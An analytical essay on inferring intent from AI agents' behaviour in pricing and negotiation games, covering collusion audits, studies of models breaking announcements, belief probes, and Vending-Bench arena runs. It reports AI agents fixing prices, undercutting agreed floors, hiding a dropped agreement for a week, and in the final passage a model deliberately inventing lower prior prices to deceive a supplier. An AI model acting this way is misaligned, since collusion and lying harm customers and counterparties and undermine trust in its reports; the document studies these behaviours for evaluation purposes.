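The audit's most important result is that most sellers could have earned more, even though a one-period price cut lost money in 946 pairs, or 92%, much as in 2020. With the rival's table fixed, finding the best possible plan is an ordinary planning problem with 225 situations, which a computer can solve exactly. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best plan earned 17.5% more on average than carrying on as before. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already doing the best they could against their partner, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

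In a prisoner's dilemma, a single deviation can lose points even when a longer plan would gain them. Suppose two players both follow Forgiver, which defects only right after its partner has exploited it, and δ is 0.95. With the usual payoffs, constant cooperation is worth 60 points to each. If an experimenter forces one player to defect once, the two then take turns exploiting each other. The forced player gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth about 51, so the deviation seems to fail badly. But a player that defects in every round alternates between 5 and 1, which is worth about 61. The forced player lost points because it went back to Forgiver after one defection and cooperated just as its partner defected.

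The 17.5% figure is hard to reconcile with the 2020 study, which reported that about half of its sessions reached a Nash equilibrium and that sellers typically gave up only 0.2% of their profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two calculations differ because the earlier one, as they read it, tested whether a seller could gain by changing one move in a situation that arises in normal play and then following its old policy. Training may also matter. When they retrained five pairs until their behavior was stable, as in the 2020 study, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to estimate the gain for fully trained sellers in general.

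The price wars therefore discourage a simple one-period cut, but they don't make high prices the sellers' best choice. As the sellers explore less, they stop encountering unusual situations and never learn what they could earn in them. By the definitions used here, their failure to undercut looks more like a misunderstanding of their rival than a strategy for avoiding price wars.

### A different learning algorithm

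These conclusions apply to Q-learning sellers in one simulated market. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, used the same market with soft actor-critic, in which neural networks learn a smooth relationship between past prices and the next one. What a seller learns at one price therefore also changes what it does at nearby prices, so it is less likely to have learned nothing about rare situations.

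After 50,000 periods, a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 36% of tests. In those cases the rival responded with a low price for one period, and then the two sellers matched each other's gradual increases until they were back at their original prices. In a session that Frick examined closely, the sellers recovered from small cuts but responded to large ones by settling permanently near the competitive price. A response that depends on the size of the cut looks more like deterrence than one that returns to the same prices after every disturbance.

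Frick also tried price cuts that lasted five periods. Of the cuts that were unprofitable when they lasted one period, 83% were still unprofitable when they lasted five, and the rest gained only hundredths of a percent. This is better evidence of deterrence than the 2020 test, but it doesn't meet the audit's standard because Frick didn't compute the best plan against each rival.

The 36% should also be compared with the figure after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level and 41% of cuts were unprofitable. At the competitive price, undercutting loses money even if nobody retaliates. A failed cut is therefore evidence of punishment only where prices are high and the rival visibly responds. Frick's sellers did charge more than the competitive price by the end, but on average they earned only about 30% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring.

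The interpretation affects what a regulator might do. In *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) assume the punishment reading and penalize sellers during training if their prices depend on whether the rival has just defected. This substantially reduced collusion, but the method also nudges sellers toward competitive play, so its success doesn't prove that punishment kept prices high. If the audit is right, separating sellers that trained together should also work, at least until they learn to coordinate with their new partners.

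### Using these tests on other agents

Four of the audit's tests can be adapted to almost any agent that deals repeatedly with others. Suppose our seller usually gets $18 from a regular buyer and turns hostile after the evaluator makes the buyer offer $12. The evaluator should also test an offer of $24, since a seller that punishes low offers has no reason to punish a high one. If the seller turns hostile again, it may be reacting to anything unusual, or it may be enforcing one exact price. If it is enforcing an exact price, it should do so consistently.

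Swapping partners tests whether the seller keeps its policy with a different buyer. A language model's experience of a buyer is mostly in its transcript, so the evaluator can keep the transcript and replace only the buyer. If the new buyer makes the same offers and the seller stops holding firm, its earlier firmness may have depended on some accidental pattern in the previous dealings. The evaluator should hide the swap from the seller, since a seller with a reputation to protect might reasonably treat a new buyer differently.

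Computing the best deviation is harder against a language model, whose next move can depend on every word it has read, than against a Q-learning seller, which has only 225 situations to respond to. The evaluator can instead try several ways of exploiting the agent, such as undercutting it every round or every other round, or train a program to find new ones. If any of them earns more than cooperating, the agent's threats don't fully deter exploitation. Even if none does, the evaluator may have missed one that would.

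The equivalent of a random table is an agent that ignores its partner. An evaluator could build one by replaying the real agent's past moves in shuffled order. If cooperation resumes just as often with the shuffled agent, the real agent's return to cooperation after a deviation is weak evidence of what it was trying to do.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put language models in charge of both sellers in a similar market. They instructed each model to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. They gave each model past prices and its own sales, but didn't tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a program. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, without the long training that Q-learning needs. A later version of the paper found that this still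 happened with GPT-5.2.

Small differences in the prompt's wording affected prices and profits. A prompt that repeated the importance of long-run profit led to near-monopoly profits. One that mentioned selling more units by lowering the price led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level.

Fish and colleagues found signs of punishment in the price records. When one seller charged a low price, the other tended to charge low prices over the next several periods, and the effect gradually faded. This response was stronger under the prompt that produced higher prices. They also reset some simulations and replaced a model's recent reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, and the model then charged more. This shows that concern about price wars can raise these models' prices, but not that the rival would have started one.

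The two sellers' prices may also move together because of ordinary competition. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, calculate that in this market even a seller that cares only about its current profit matches roughly 30% to 45% of a rival's price cut.

Tran and Yu ran the forced-deviation test on language models. They copied a market partway through, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the rival's prices in the copy and the original. Both used the same random seeds, so that most differences would come from the cut. A rival that matches the cut has a response of 1. For example, if both sellers charge 1.81 and one cuts to 1.63, the rival also moves to 1.63. As a check, they told a model to punish price cuts, and the test detected the punishment, with a response of 1.72.

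The table shows some of their results. The indices are 0 for competition and 1 for a monopoly or cartel.

| Sellers | Price index | Profit index | Response to a cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted only | 1.86 | −0.21 | 0.09 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted as in Fish and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.2, prompted as in Fish and colleagues | 1.23 | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |
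| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a price-matching rival | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that undercuts | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |

Of the nine prompted sellers, only GPT-5.2 met the researchers' criteria for punishing price cuts. It matched cuts in full, whereas a seller maximizing only current profit would have lowered its price far less. But only two of its eight sessions reached a cartel-like outcome, and it was unclear whether cutting the price was profitable. GPT-5.2 responds to undercutting, but it isn't clear that this response keeps its prices high. The test also used only one-period deviations, so a longer deviation plan might exploit GPT-5.2 as it did the Q-learning sellers.

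Qwen3-8B charged far more than a monopolist would and earned less than it would have under competition. When Tran and Yu multiplied all the money amounts by ten, which shouldn't affect how high a well-reasoned price is relative to the benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's index fell from 1.86 to 0.98. Its prices seem to have reflected a fixed notion of what a price should look like. An evaluator who saw only the second figure could have mistaken this for nearly perfect cartel pricing.

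The last two rows of the table come from a small model that Tran and Yu trained by trial and error against two rivals. One rival copied the model's last price, so undercutting it was pointless, and the model learned to keep prices high but never learned to respond to a cut. The other rival cheated by undercutting, and the model learned to match its cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself. Both pairs earned about the same cartel profits, but undercutting was profitable in the pair trained against the copying rival and lost money in the pair trained against the undercutting rival. The difference was not entirely reliable, since a 10% cut lost money in only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

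The model that never responds was right to keep its prices high against the price-matching rival, because that rival would have matched any cut. The same policy misses an easy profit against a copy of the model, because the copy would not respond if the model cut its prices.

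## What agents' reasoning and messages reveal about intent

Q-learning sellers leave nothing behind but prices. An LLM agent usually writes something before it acts, and the text can separate explanations that fit the same action. Suppose our seller refuses $12 and its log contains one of these notes:

- "My floor is $15, whoever asks." If the seller wrote this before any buyer appeared, the refusal carries out a plan and is unlikely to be a slip.
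- "If I refuse, the next buyers will open at $15." This forecast can be compared with what buyers do. It also implies that the seller would accept if no later buyers were coming.
- "The good costs me $13, so I'd lose a dollar." The good costs $10, so this points to a misunderstanding.

The evaluator can check whether a note affected the agent's decision by editing the note and letting the agent continue from there. If the seller accepts after the evaluator changes the $13 cost in its notes to $10, the wrong cost probably caused the refusal. Fish and colleagues ran this kind of test on their pricing agents.

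### Reasons given before and after the act

Unlike reasoning written before a choice, an explanation requested afterwards can't have influenced the choice, and the agent writing it already knows what it has to justify. To test such an explanation, an evaluator could change a refusal in the log to an acceptance and ask a fresh copy of the agent why it accepted. If the copy defends the acceptance just as fluently, the original explanation is weak evidence of what caused the refusal.

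Reasons written before an answer can also mislead, because the answer may already be fixed and the argument written to fit it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), among others, as evidence that a model's explanation of its answer can be plausible but have no causal connection to how it reached that answer.

An agent's reasoning can also present a mistake as strategy. Suppose the seller accepts $12 in 97 of 100 reruns. In the other three, its reasoning happens to start with a sentence about not looking weak and continues from there to a refusal. Each of those three logs contains a coherent argument for building a reputation, but the opening sentence that led to it came up by chance. An evaluator with only one of those logs would conclude that the refusal was deliberate, so it is worth rerunning the decision before giving the reasoning much weight.

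The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that visible reasoning is also becoming less informative in general, and that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Planned and unplanned breaches

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick into groups of five for ten rounds of six different games. In each round, each agent first wrote a private plan, then publicly announced what it would do, and finally chose its action after seeing everyone's announcements. Agents were free to act differently from what they had announced.

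One of the games was the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split the bill equally. Each orders either an expensive dish, which costs $8 and is worth $10 to the diner, or a cheap one, which costs $2 and is worth $5. Ordering the expensive dish adds $5 of enjoyment and only $1.20 to the diner's share of the bill, so the diner comes out $3.80 ahead whatever the others order. But each diner ends up with $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and only $2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

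Comparing the three stages separates a planned breach from a failure to follow through:

| Private plan | Announcement | Order | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Cheap | Expensive | Planned breach |
| Cheap | Cheap | Expensive | Unplanned breach |
| Expensive | Cheap | Cheap | Planned breach, not carried out |
| Cheap | Cheap | Cheap | Honest throughout |

The share of breaches that were planned is the fraction of broken announcements that already differed from the agent's private plan. The next table gives some results for groups in which all five agents were the same model. In El Farol, going to a bar pays $10 if fewer than half the group go and loses $5 otherwise, while staying home pays nothing. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone loses $5 if nobody volunteers. Otherwise, volunteers get nothing and the others get $1 each.

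| Game and model | Announcements broken, first round | Second round | Last round | All rounds | Share of breaches planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 90% | 97% | 92% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Diner's dilemma, Claude | 100% | 6% | 21% | 27% | 98% |
| Diner's dilemma, Llama | 96% | 99% | 98% | 98% | Over 99% |
| El Farol, Llama | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Public goods, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 62% | 5% | 26% | 92% |
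| Volunteer's dilemma, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 19% | 33% | 29% | 4% |

None of the three models was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude, for example, broke 62% of its announcements in the volunteer's dilemma but none in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort in the group.

An agent can break fewer of its announcements without cooperating more. In the diner's dilemma, Claude's average payoff was about $2 in every round, so it must have kept ordering the expensive dish. After the first round, it mostly stopped announcing that it would order the cheap one.

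Nearly all of GPT-5.2's breaches in the volunteer's dilemma were unplanned by this measure, but they weren't necessarily mistakes. If an agent sincerely announces that it will volunteer and then sees others announce the same, it can expect to gain $1 by backing out. The researchers asked each agent to plan how it would react to the others' announcements, but their classification uses only the action it said it intended. An agent that planned to volunteer unless somebody else did would therefore count as having broken its word without planning to. An evaluator should check the conditional part of the plan before calling such a breach a failure to follow through.

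The same caution applies when an agent plans a breach but doesn't carry it out. In 22% of its El Farol decisions, Claude planned to break its word but then kept it, perhaps because it revised its estimate of how crowded the bar would be after seeing the other announcements.

The high planned shares are also partly a result of the experiment's design. Before each agent acted, its prompt included its private plan, which stated the action it intended. A model that tends to continue a text consistently would follow that plan whether or not it had any settled intention. Hiding the plan from some agents and giving others a plan they hadn't written would test this. If hidden plans still predicted what agents did, they would be much better evidence of intent.

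A smaller problem affects games with six possible actions, such as public goods. In these games, an agent can plan one action, announce another and take a third. The paper says it doesn't count such cases as planned, but its formula does, so the planned shares for these games may be somewhat too high.

A planned action can still be a mistake. Llama's payoffs in El Farol imply that it stayed home in 999 of 1,000 decisions. In nearly all of them, it had privately planned to stay home and publicly announced that it would go. Announcing that you will go might keep others out of the bar, but that only helps if you then go yourself. Any one of the five players could have earned $10 by going while the others stayed home. Since Llama planned to stay home, its choice wasn't a slip, and the most likely explanation is that it misunderstood the game.

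### When words and actions disagree

Llama's behavior in the diner's dilemma is harder to explain. In groups of five Llama agents, each one usually announced that it would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Someone who read only the announcements would expect selfish diners, but the agents cooperated reliably and averaged $2.99 out of the $3 available from full cooperation.

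Llama's orders should carry more weight than its announcements in predicting what it will do next. The announcements cost nothing and were wrong 98% of the time, whereas each cheap order gave up $3.80. Llama's private plans, however, predicted its orders almost perfectly, which is good evidence that the orders weren't slips.

It is less clear why the Llama agents ordered the cheap dish. An agent trying to build a reputation for cooperation should announce the cheap dish as well as order it, but the Llama agents' announcements seem to have ruined their reputation. After each round, the agents rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5. The Llama agents' average rating was 1.07, even though nearly all of them were cooperating.

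Llama's results with different partners help narrow down why it cooperated. When one Llama announced first in a group with four Claude agents, it averaged $0.02 a round and they averaged $2.62. We would expect those payoffs if the Claude agents always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about 52% of the time. With four GPT-5.2 agents, the same calculation has Llama ordering the cheap dish 31% of the time. So Llama cooperated less with partners that exploited it, but it still gave up $3.80 on many of its orders and got nothing in return. That looks more like a preference or a misunderstanding than a reputation strategy.

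Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. But Llama breaks nearly all of its own announcements, so it would be odd for it to trust others'. The researchers also measured who follows whose announcements. In the group with four Claude agents, Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements 55% of the time, and Claude's orders matched Llama's announcements 80% of the time. These rates don't settle the matter, because an agent that always orders the expensive dish will match everyone who announces it, without following anyone.

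### Actions that don't follow from the agent's beliefs

A plan shows what an agent intends to do. To judge whether the plan makes sense, an evaluator also needs to know what the agent expects to happen.

Suppose the seller will make only one sale and nobody will hear about it. The buyer has offered $12, and the seller can accept or hold out for $15, in which case the buyer either pays or leaves for good. Accepting earns $2. Holding out earns $5 if the buyer pays and nothing otherwise, so it is worth more on average when the chance of payment is above 40%. If the seller thinks that chance is 60%, holding out is reasonable, even if the buyer then leaves. If it thinks the chance is only 10%, holding out is worth $0.50, and the seller is giving up $1.50 by its own estimate.

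If an agent accepts a loss without expecting a useful response from others, now or later, that is evidence of a mistake, because a commitment or reputation strategy benefits the agent only through how others respond. The evidence is strongest when the agent's goal is known, since a seller that rejects a low offer might simply prefer not to sell cheaply or be keeping to a price floor set in advance.

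*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* applies this idea to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In its main test, a model played a repeated game with two actions against an opponent that chose between them with fixed probabilities. The model received the payoffs and the history and had to reply with only the letter of its next action.

The researchers measured the model's beliefs about the opponent in two ways. They asked the model for the opponent's probabilities, and they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates those probabilities from the model's internal activity. They trained the probe on games where they knew the right answer and tested it on new games. Across five tasks, which also included a card game and a word game, the probe was more accurate than the model's statements in four.

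The models' internal beliefs matched what they had seen less closely as the inference got harder. When two types of opponent differed only in how often they chose each action, the probe identified the opponent's type more than 75% of the time in the two larger models. When the types also behaved differently in different kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' beliefs also responded less and less to new evidence as a game went on.

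The link between belief and action was also weak. In about 95% of games, the model would have earned more by playing the best response to the belief the probe decoded than it did with its own play. Llama's choices captured about 34% of the possible gain over random play, and acting on the decoded belief would have captured 96% of the rest. When the researchers pushed a model's internal activity toward a different belief about the opponent, its choices moved in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

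The probe may not have found a belief in this case. A simple predictor trained directly on the game information estimated the opponent's probabilities almost as well, since those probabilities are close to the share of rounds in which the opponent chose each action. The probe may therefore have done some of the counting itself. But the researchers found the same gap when they used the models' stated beliefs, and the probe's counting can't explain that result.

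The payoff comparison also covers only one round at a time. The prompt told the models that players might adapt their strategies, so a model could have accepted less now to influence its opponent later. Another result makes this unlikely to explain much of the loss. When the best response was labeled "A", the models often chose it with more than 90% probability, but when the researchers swapped the labels so that it became "B", the models were much less likely to choose it. A strategy for influencing an opponent would not depend on what the actions are called. An evaluator can run this check on any agent without access to its internal activity.

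These models had to answer without reasoning first, and newer ones do better. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap between belief and action largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three. Telling the open models what they already believed, by putting the decoded belief into the prompt, strongly affected their choices but didn't reliably improve their scores.

### Whether a stated intention drives the next move

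*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested whether agents change their actions less often when they exchange messages. Four small open models (versions of Qwen, Granite, Gemma and Falcon with 7 to 9 billion parameters) played 19,200 ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma. In half of the games, each agent sent a non-binding, one-sentence message before every move. On average, agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

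Without messages, Qwen switched actions 94% of the time and Granite 92%. An agent that picks an action at random with fixed probability p switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than half the time. The models alternated even in a game where one action was always better, and the two players often switched together, both cooperating and then both defecting. Neither two tit-for-tat players nor two players taking turns to exploit each other could produce that pattern. The models may simply have avoided repeating their last answer, but an observer could easily mistake such regular play for a policy.

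Messages might steady an agent because it sticks to what it said, but there are other possibilities. The researchers therefore replayed the same decisions with different messages in the prompt and calculated how likely each model was to switch. These are the results for Qwen, the model with the clearest effects:

| Message shown before the move | Reduction in expected switching, compared with no message |
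|---|---|
| The partner's message | 12.9 points |
| The agent's own message | 4.7 points |
| Unrelated text | 7.4 points |
| Unrelated text presented as the partner's message | −8.2 points (more switching) |

Qwen's own stated intention steadied its next move less than unrelated text did, and Granite's and Gemma's own messages made almost no difference to their moves. So the large effect in full games probably doesn't come mainly from agents keeping their word. It may come from what the partner says or from the steadier history that builds up over several rounds. However, the replays measured only steadiness, which doesn't show whether agents kept their word. An agent that said it would switch moves, for example, would break its word by staying with the same one.

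The models also interpreted messages in light of what the partner had done, so the same message could have opposite effects. Compared with a message about mutual benefit, a message about putting oneself first shifted Gemma's expected switching by 12 points in one direction if the partner had just cooperated and by 24 points in the other if it had just defected.

The researchers also altered the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon during the prisoner's dilemma. They found the average difference in activity between prompts with a mutual-benefit message and prompts with a self-interested one, then removed that component when the model chose an action but not when it wrote its messages. Removing it at one of Qwen's later layers raised switching from 6% to 70%. Qwen was usually confident in each choice, so it was alternating rather than acting at random. In Falcon, switching rose by as much as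 58 percentage points.

This shows that steady play in these models depends on something related to the content of messages. The removed component could represent the action itself rather than a stated intention, because the two kinds of message also favor different actions. Lorè and colleagues also didn't test whether removing a random component of the same size would disrupt play too. And the models are far smaller than the ones companies use as agents.

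If the evaluator can edit an agent's prompt, a more direct test would be to replace the agent's announcement with the opposite one just before it acts, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the action changes too. If the action rarely changes, the announcement probably isn't what drives the agent's behavior.

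## Evidence from negotiation, business and crisis simulations

In a simulated business, an agent may spend hundreds of days haggling with suppliers and making deals with competitors, then break some of those deals. Compared with a record of a prisoner's dilemma, the agent's log is more like what a company would have to examine after something went wrong. The log is also harder to interpret, because the agent has far more options and the evaluator usually doesn't know which is best.

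### Trades that fail and trades worth refusing

An agent can make more money by proposing deals that others often turn down. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people played a trading game in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of each color. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. The players took turns proposing a total of nine trades, and the other two could accept or reject each one.

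The researchers gave the same starting positions to groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024) and to "Bayesian agents", which are programs written for this game. A Bayesian agent uses the trades that others have accepted and rejected to estimate what chips are worth to them, then proposes the trade with the highest expected profit for itself.

The Bayesian agents captured 74% to 80% of the possible gains from trade, compared with 54% to 69% for people and GPT-4o and 42% to 45% for Gemini. They usually asked for more chips than they offered, and the other players often rejected their proposals. The language models tended to offer many chips in exchange for a few, and the other players readily accepted.

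A small calculation shows why the rejections were worth it. Suppose a player values red chips at $0.90 each and wants six of them. It knows only the range of the other players' values and assumes they will accept any trade that leaves them better off.

| Green chips offered for six red | Chance that someone accepts | Profit if someone accepts | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 92% | $0.90 | $0.83 |
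| 5 | 58% | $2.90 | $1.68 |
| 2 | 14% | $4.40 | $0.63 |

Five chips is the best offer, although it fails 42% of the time. A score based on deals closed would rank the nine-chip offer higher, even though it earns half as much. The proposer can also use a rejection to adjust the next offer. If both players turn down five green chips, a red chip must be worth more than about $0.42 to each of them.

These failed proposals differ from our seller's refusal of $12. A Bayesian agent accepted any offer that left it better off, so it would have taken the $12. Its success shows that an agent can do well despite many failed deals, but it isn't evidence that turning down a profitable offer is a good strategy.

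Qian and colleagues also searched each game for better opportunities that players had missed. One player gained $1.80 by giving up nine of its ten red chips, then received an offer worth $2.00 that it no longer had the chips to accept. Taking a profitable offer can therefore be a mistake in hindsight, even if the player had no reason to expect a better one. When judging proposers, they left out proposals that nobody accepted, because a rejection "could be a mistake, but it could also be strategic signaling".

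A benchmark can label some refusals as right or wrong if it fixes what the item is worth to each side. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives the seller a minimum price and the buyer a maximum, and hides each from the other side. The agents make binding offers separately from their messages, so a program can score every offer and reply. A seller with a minimum of $10 is right to refuse $9. If the buyer's maximum is $9, no price suits both and the agents should not make a deal, but a score based on deals closed would count this as a failure.

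An evaluator can't tell from these limits alone whether a seller should refuse $12 from a buyer who would pay up to $18. The answer depends on what the buyer would do next, which the evaluator can know exactly if the buyer is a script. Suppose that after a refusal, the script offers $18 with probability q and otherwise leaves. Refusing then earns the seller 8q dollars on average, compared with $2 for accepting, so refusing is right when q is above 1/4. If the buyer is a language model, the evaluator can estimate q by replaying the refusal many times. Either way, the label records whether refusing was the best response to this buyer. If the seller couldn't have known q, the benchmark may mark a sensible decision as wrong.

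A seller may also have good reason to refuse $12 and then accept it. Suppose that after a refusal, the buyer raises the offer to $15 with probability 30%, repeats $12 with probability 63%, and leaves with probability 7%. Refusing once and then accepting any offer that follows is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.63 × 2 = $2.76 on average, compared with $2 for accepting $12 immediately. An evaluator who saw the seller refuse $12 and then accept it might call the refusal a mistake, even though it let the seller find out at little risk whether the buyer would pay more. This is ordinary bargaining rather than a reputation strategy, because it works even if no other buyer hears about it.

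Bergemann and colleagues had five leading models play 15,000 negotiations, with every model facing every model as both buyer and seller. The model that won the largest share of the gains opened far from its own limit and then conceded at a measured pace. Its early firmness didn't prevent it from closing the most deals. The most accommodating model got the smallest share as a buyer and closed the fewest deals in that role.

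The choice of score also matters when developers train agents. The researchers first trained two small Qwen3 models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but reduced the number of deals. Further training by trial and error against a fixed opponent brought the number of deals back up, but some of the gains were lost. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish a sensible walk-away from an agreement that loses money.

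### A price floor that lasted no time at all

Competition between businesses rarely has a right answer, while negotiations with known limits have one at least some of the time. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a year of running a vending machine and scores the model on its final bank balance. In a version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location. The prompt includes an instruction to do whatever it takes to make money, so an agent that cheats a competitor may be following its instructions.

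Andon Labs published results in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. As Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch report, all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within a couple of days. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

To see whether this was a good plan, suppose 90 customers come each day. They split evenly when prices are equal and otherwise all go to the cheapest machine. Keeping the agreement earns each machine 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. Undercutting earns 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 a day until the others respond. If they respond by selling at cost forever, keeping the agreement is better when

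δ ≥ (57.60 − 19.50)/57.60 ≈ 0.66.

A model scored on its year-end balance has little reason to value a dollar today much more than a dollar tomorrow. In this simplified market, cheating on the first day is therefore a bad idea if competitors notice quickly and never forgive, but a good one if they notice late, forgive easily or were about to cheat anyway.

Sol's sales pitch makes the price cut harder to understand. If everyone was going to sell out at $2.15, the cut lost Sol a cent per bottle and gained it only a faster sale. Perhaps it cut the price to restock sooner. It may not have believed its own forecast, or may have forgotten it by the time it set the price.

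A commitment to the floor can't explain the cut, and neither can a wish to be known for keeping agreements. Several other explanations remain:

| Why Sol charged $2.14 | How well it fits | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Poorly, because a random price would rarely land one cent below the floor | Rerun the decision many times from the moment the others agreed |
| Habit of charging a cent less than competitors | Well | Let the others charge $2.40 with no agreement, and see whether Sol charges $2.39 |
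| Misunderstanding, such as thinking that a competitor had already cut its price | Possible | Tell Sol that both competitors are charging $2.15 |
| Wish to finish ahead of the others, whatever it earns | Well | Offer Sol a deal that raises its profit but raises theirs more |
| Plan to lure the others into charging more and then undercut them | Well | Look for the price cut in Sol's private plans before it proposed the floor |

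Sol may have planned to undercut the others, which is the explanation most readers would choose. But it could also have proposed the price floor sincerely and then followed a habit of charging a cent less than everyone else, which would have produced the same price.

Andon Labs also counted broken agreements. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarizes the TechCrunch report, Opus 5 broke 11, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Without the number of agreements each model made, these counts don't establish that Opus 5 was the least reliable. Breaking 11 out of 12 agreements would suggest a different policy from breaking 11 out of 50. It also matters who broke an agreement first, since abandoning one that the other side has already broken is retaliation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels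 in all six of its arena games. If the 11 breaches come from those six games, it broke about two agreements per game.

In one case, Opus 5 dropped an agreement with Kimi and didn't tell it for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi's prices. Suppose Kimi kept to the agreed price throughout and lost money as a result. It may have been committed to keeping its word, trying to be seen as a dependable partner, or unaware that it was being undercut. An evaluator could go back to the first day of that week and tell a copy of Kimi that Opus had cut its price. If the copy cuts its own price at once, Kimi probably held its price because it didn't know about the cut. If the copy doesn't, the evaluator could tell another copy that its competitors are about to close for good, which removes any reason to impress them.

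It isn't clear that Opus 5 earned more by breaking agreements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links Opus 5's broken agreements to the record $11,182 it reportedly earned over a year of competition. But the Andon Labs leaderboard lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average when it ran a machine alone, with no competitors to betray, so the figure can't show whether betrayal raised its earnings.

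### Agents that refuse to collude

In September 2026, Andon Labs ran four arena games with newer models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. This time none of the models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games and finished with $10,530 on average, while Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 ended with about $8,000 each.

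Refusing to join a cartel can reduce an agent's immediate profit, since it gives up the higher price it could have charged. Opus 5.5's thirty refusals are unlikely to be slips. It may have had a norm against price-fixing, expected the others to cheat, or feared being caught. Fear and principle lead to the same refusals while the agent thinks someone may be checking. To separate them, an evaluator could set the simulation in a market where such agreements are legal. A model that fears punishment should then become willing to join, as should one whose norm is to obey the law, while a model with a norm against cheating customers should still refuse.

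Opus 5.5 earned less than GPT-6 Sol in the arena, but it also earned less when each ran a machine alone ($9,235 compared with $14,428), so the results can't show how much it lost by refusing to collude. We also can't attribute the absence of cartels in September to better behavior by the Claude models alone, because both of Opus's competitors changed between July and September, and a cartel needs willing partners. Claude models also differ in how readily they collude. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price collusion in a group with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

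Four games are too few to show that a group of models doesn't collude. A group that formed cartels in half of its games would still form none in four games about 6% of the time. The thirty refusals are weaker evidence than thirty independent refusals would be, because most came from the same few runs. Once a model has written in its notes that it won't fix prices, it is likely to repeat that answer for the rest of the year. Fable 5's rate is also uncertain, since 9 cartels in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 43% to 95%.

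The September games also don't show how Opus 5.5 would behave inside a cartel, because it never joined one and so had no agreement to keep or break. To test whether it keeps its word to competitors, researchers would have to put it in that situation deliberately, much as economists force a pricing algorithm to deviate.

### Lies, bad memory and suspicion

False statements raise the same problem as costly refusals, because a wrong price in an email may be a bargaining tactic or an error. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up on purpose.

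The second condition gives stronger evidence. In one run, Opus 5.5 sent a new supplier a list of prices that it said its previous distributor had charged. Every price was between 78% and 80% of the real one. Bad memory would have made some prices too high and others too low. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 put the real prices at about 1.2 times a benchmark and aimed for 0.95 times that benchmark, which is about 79% of the real prices.

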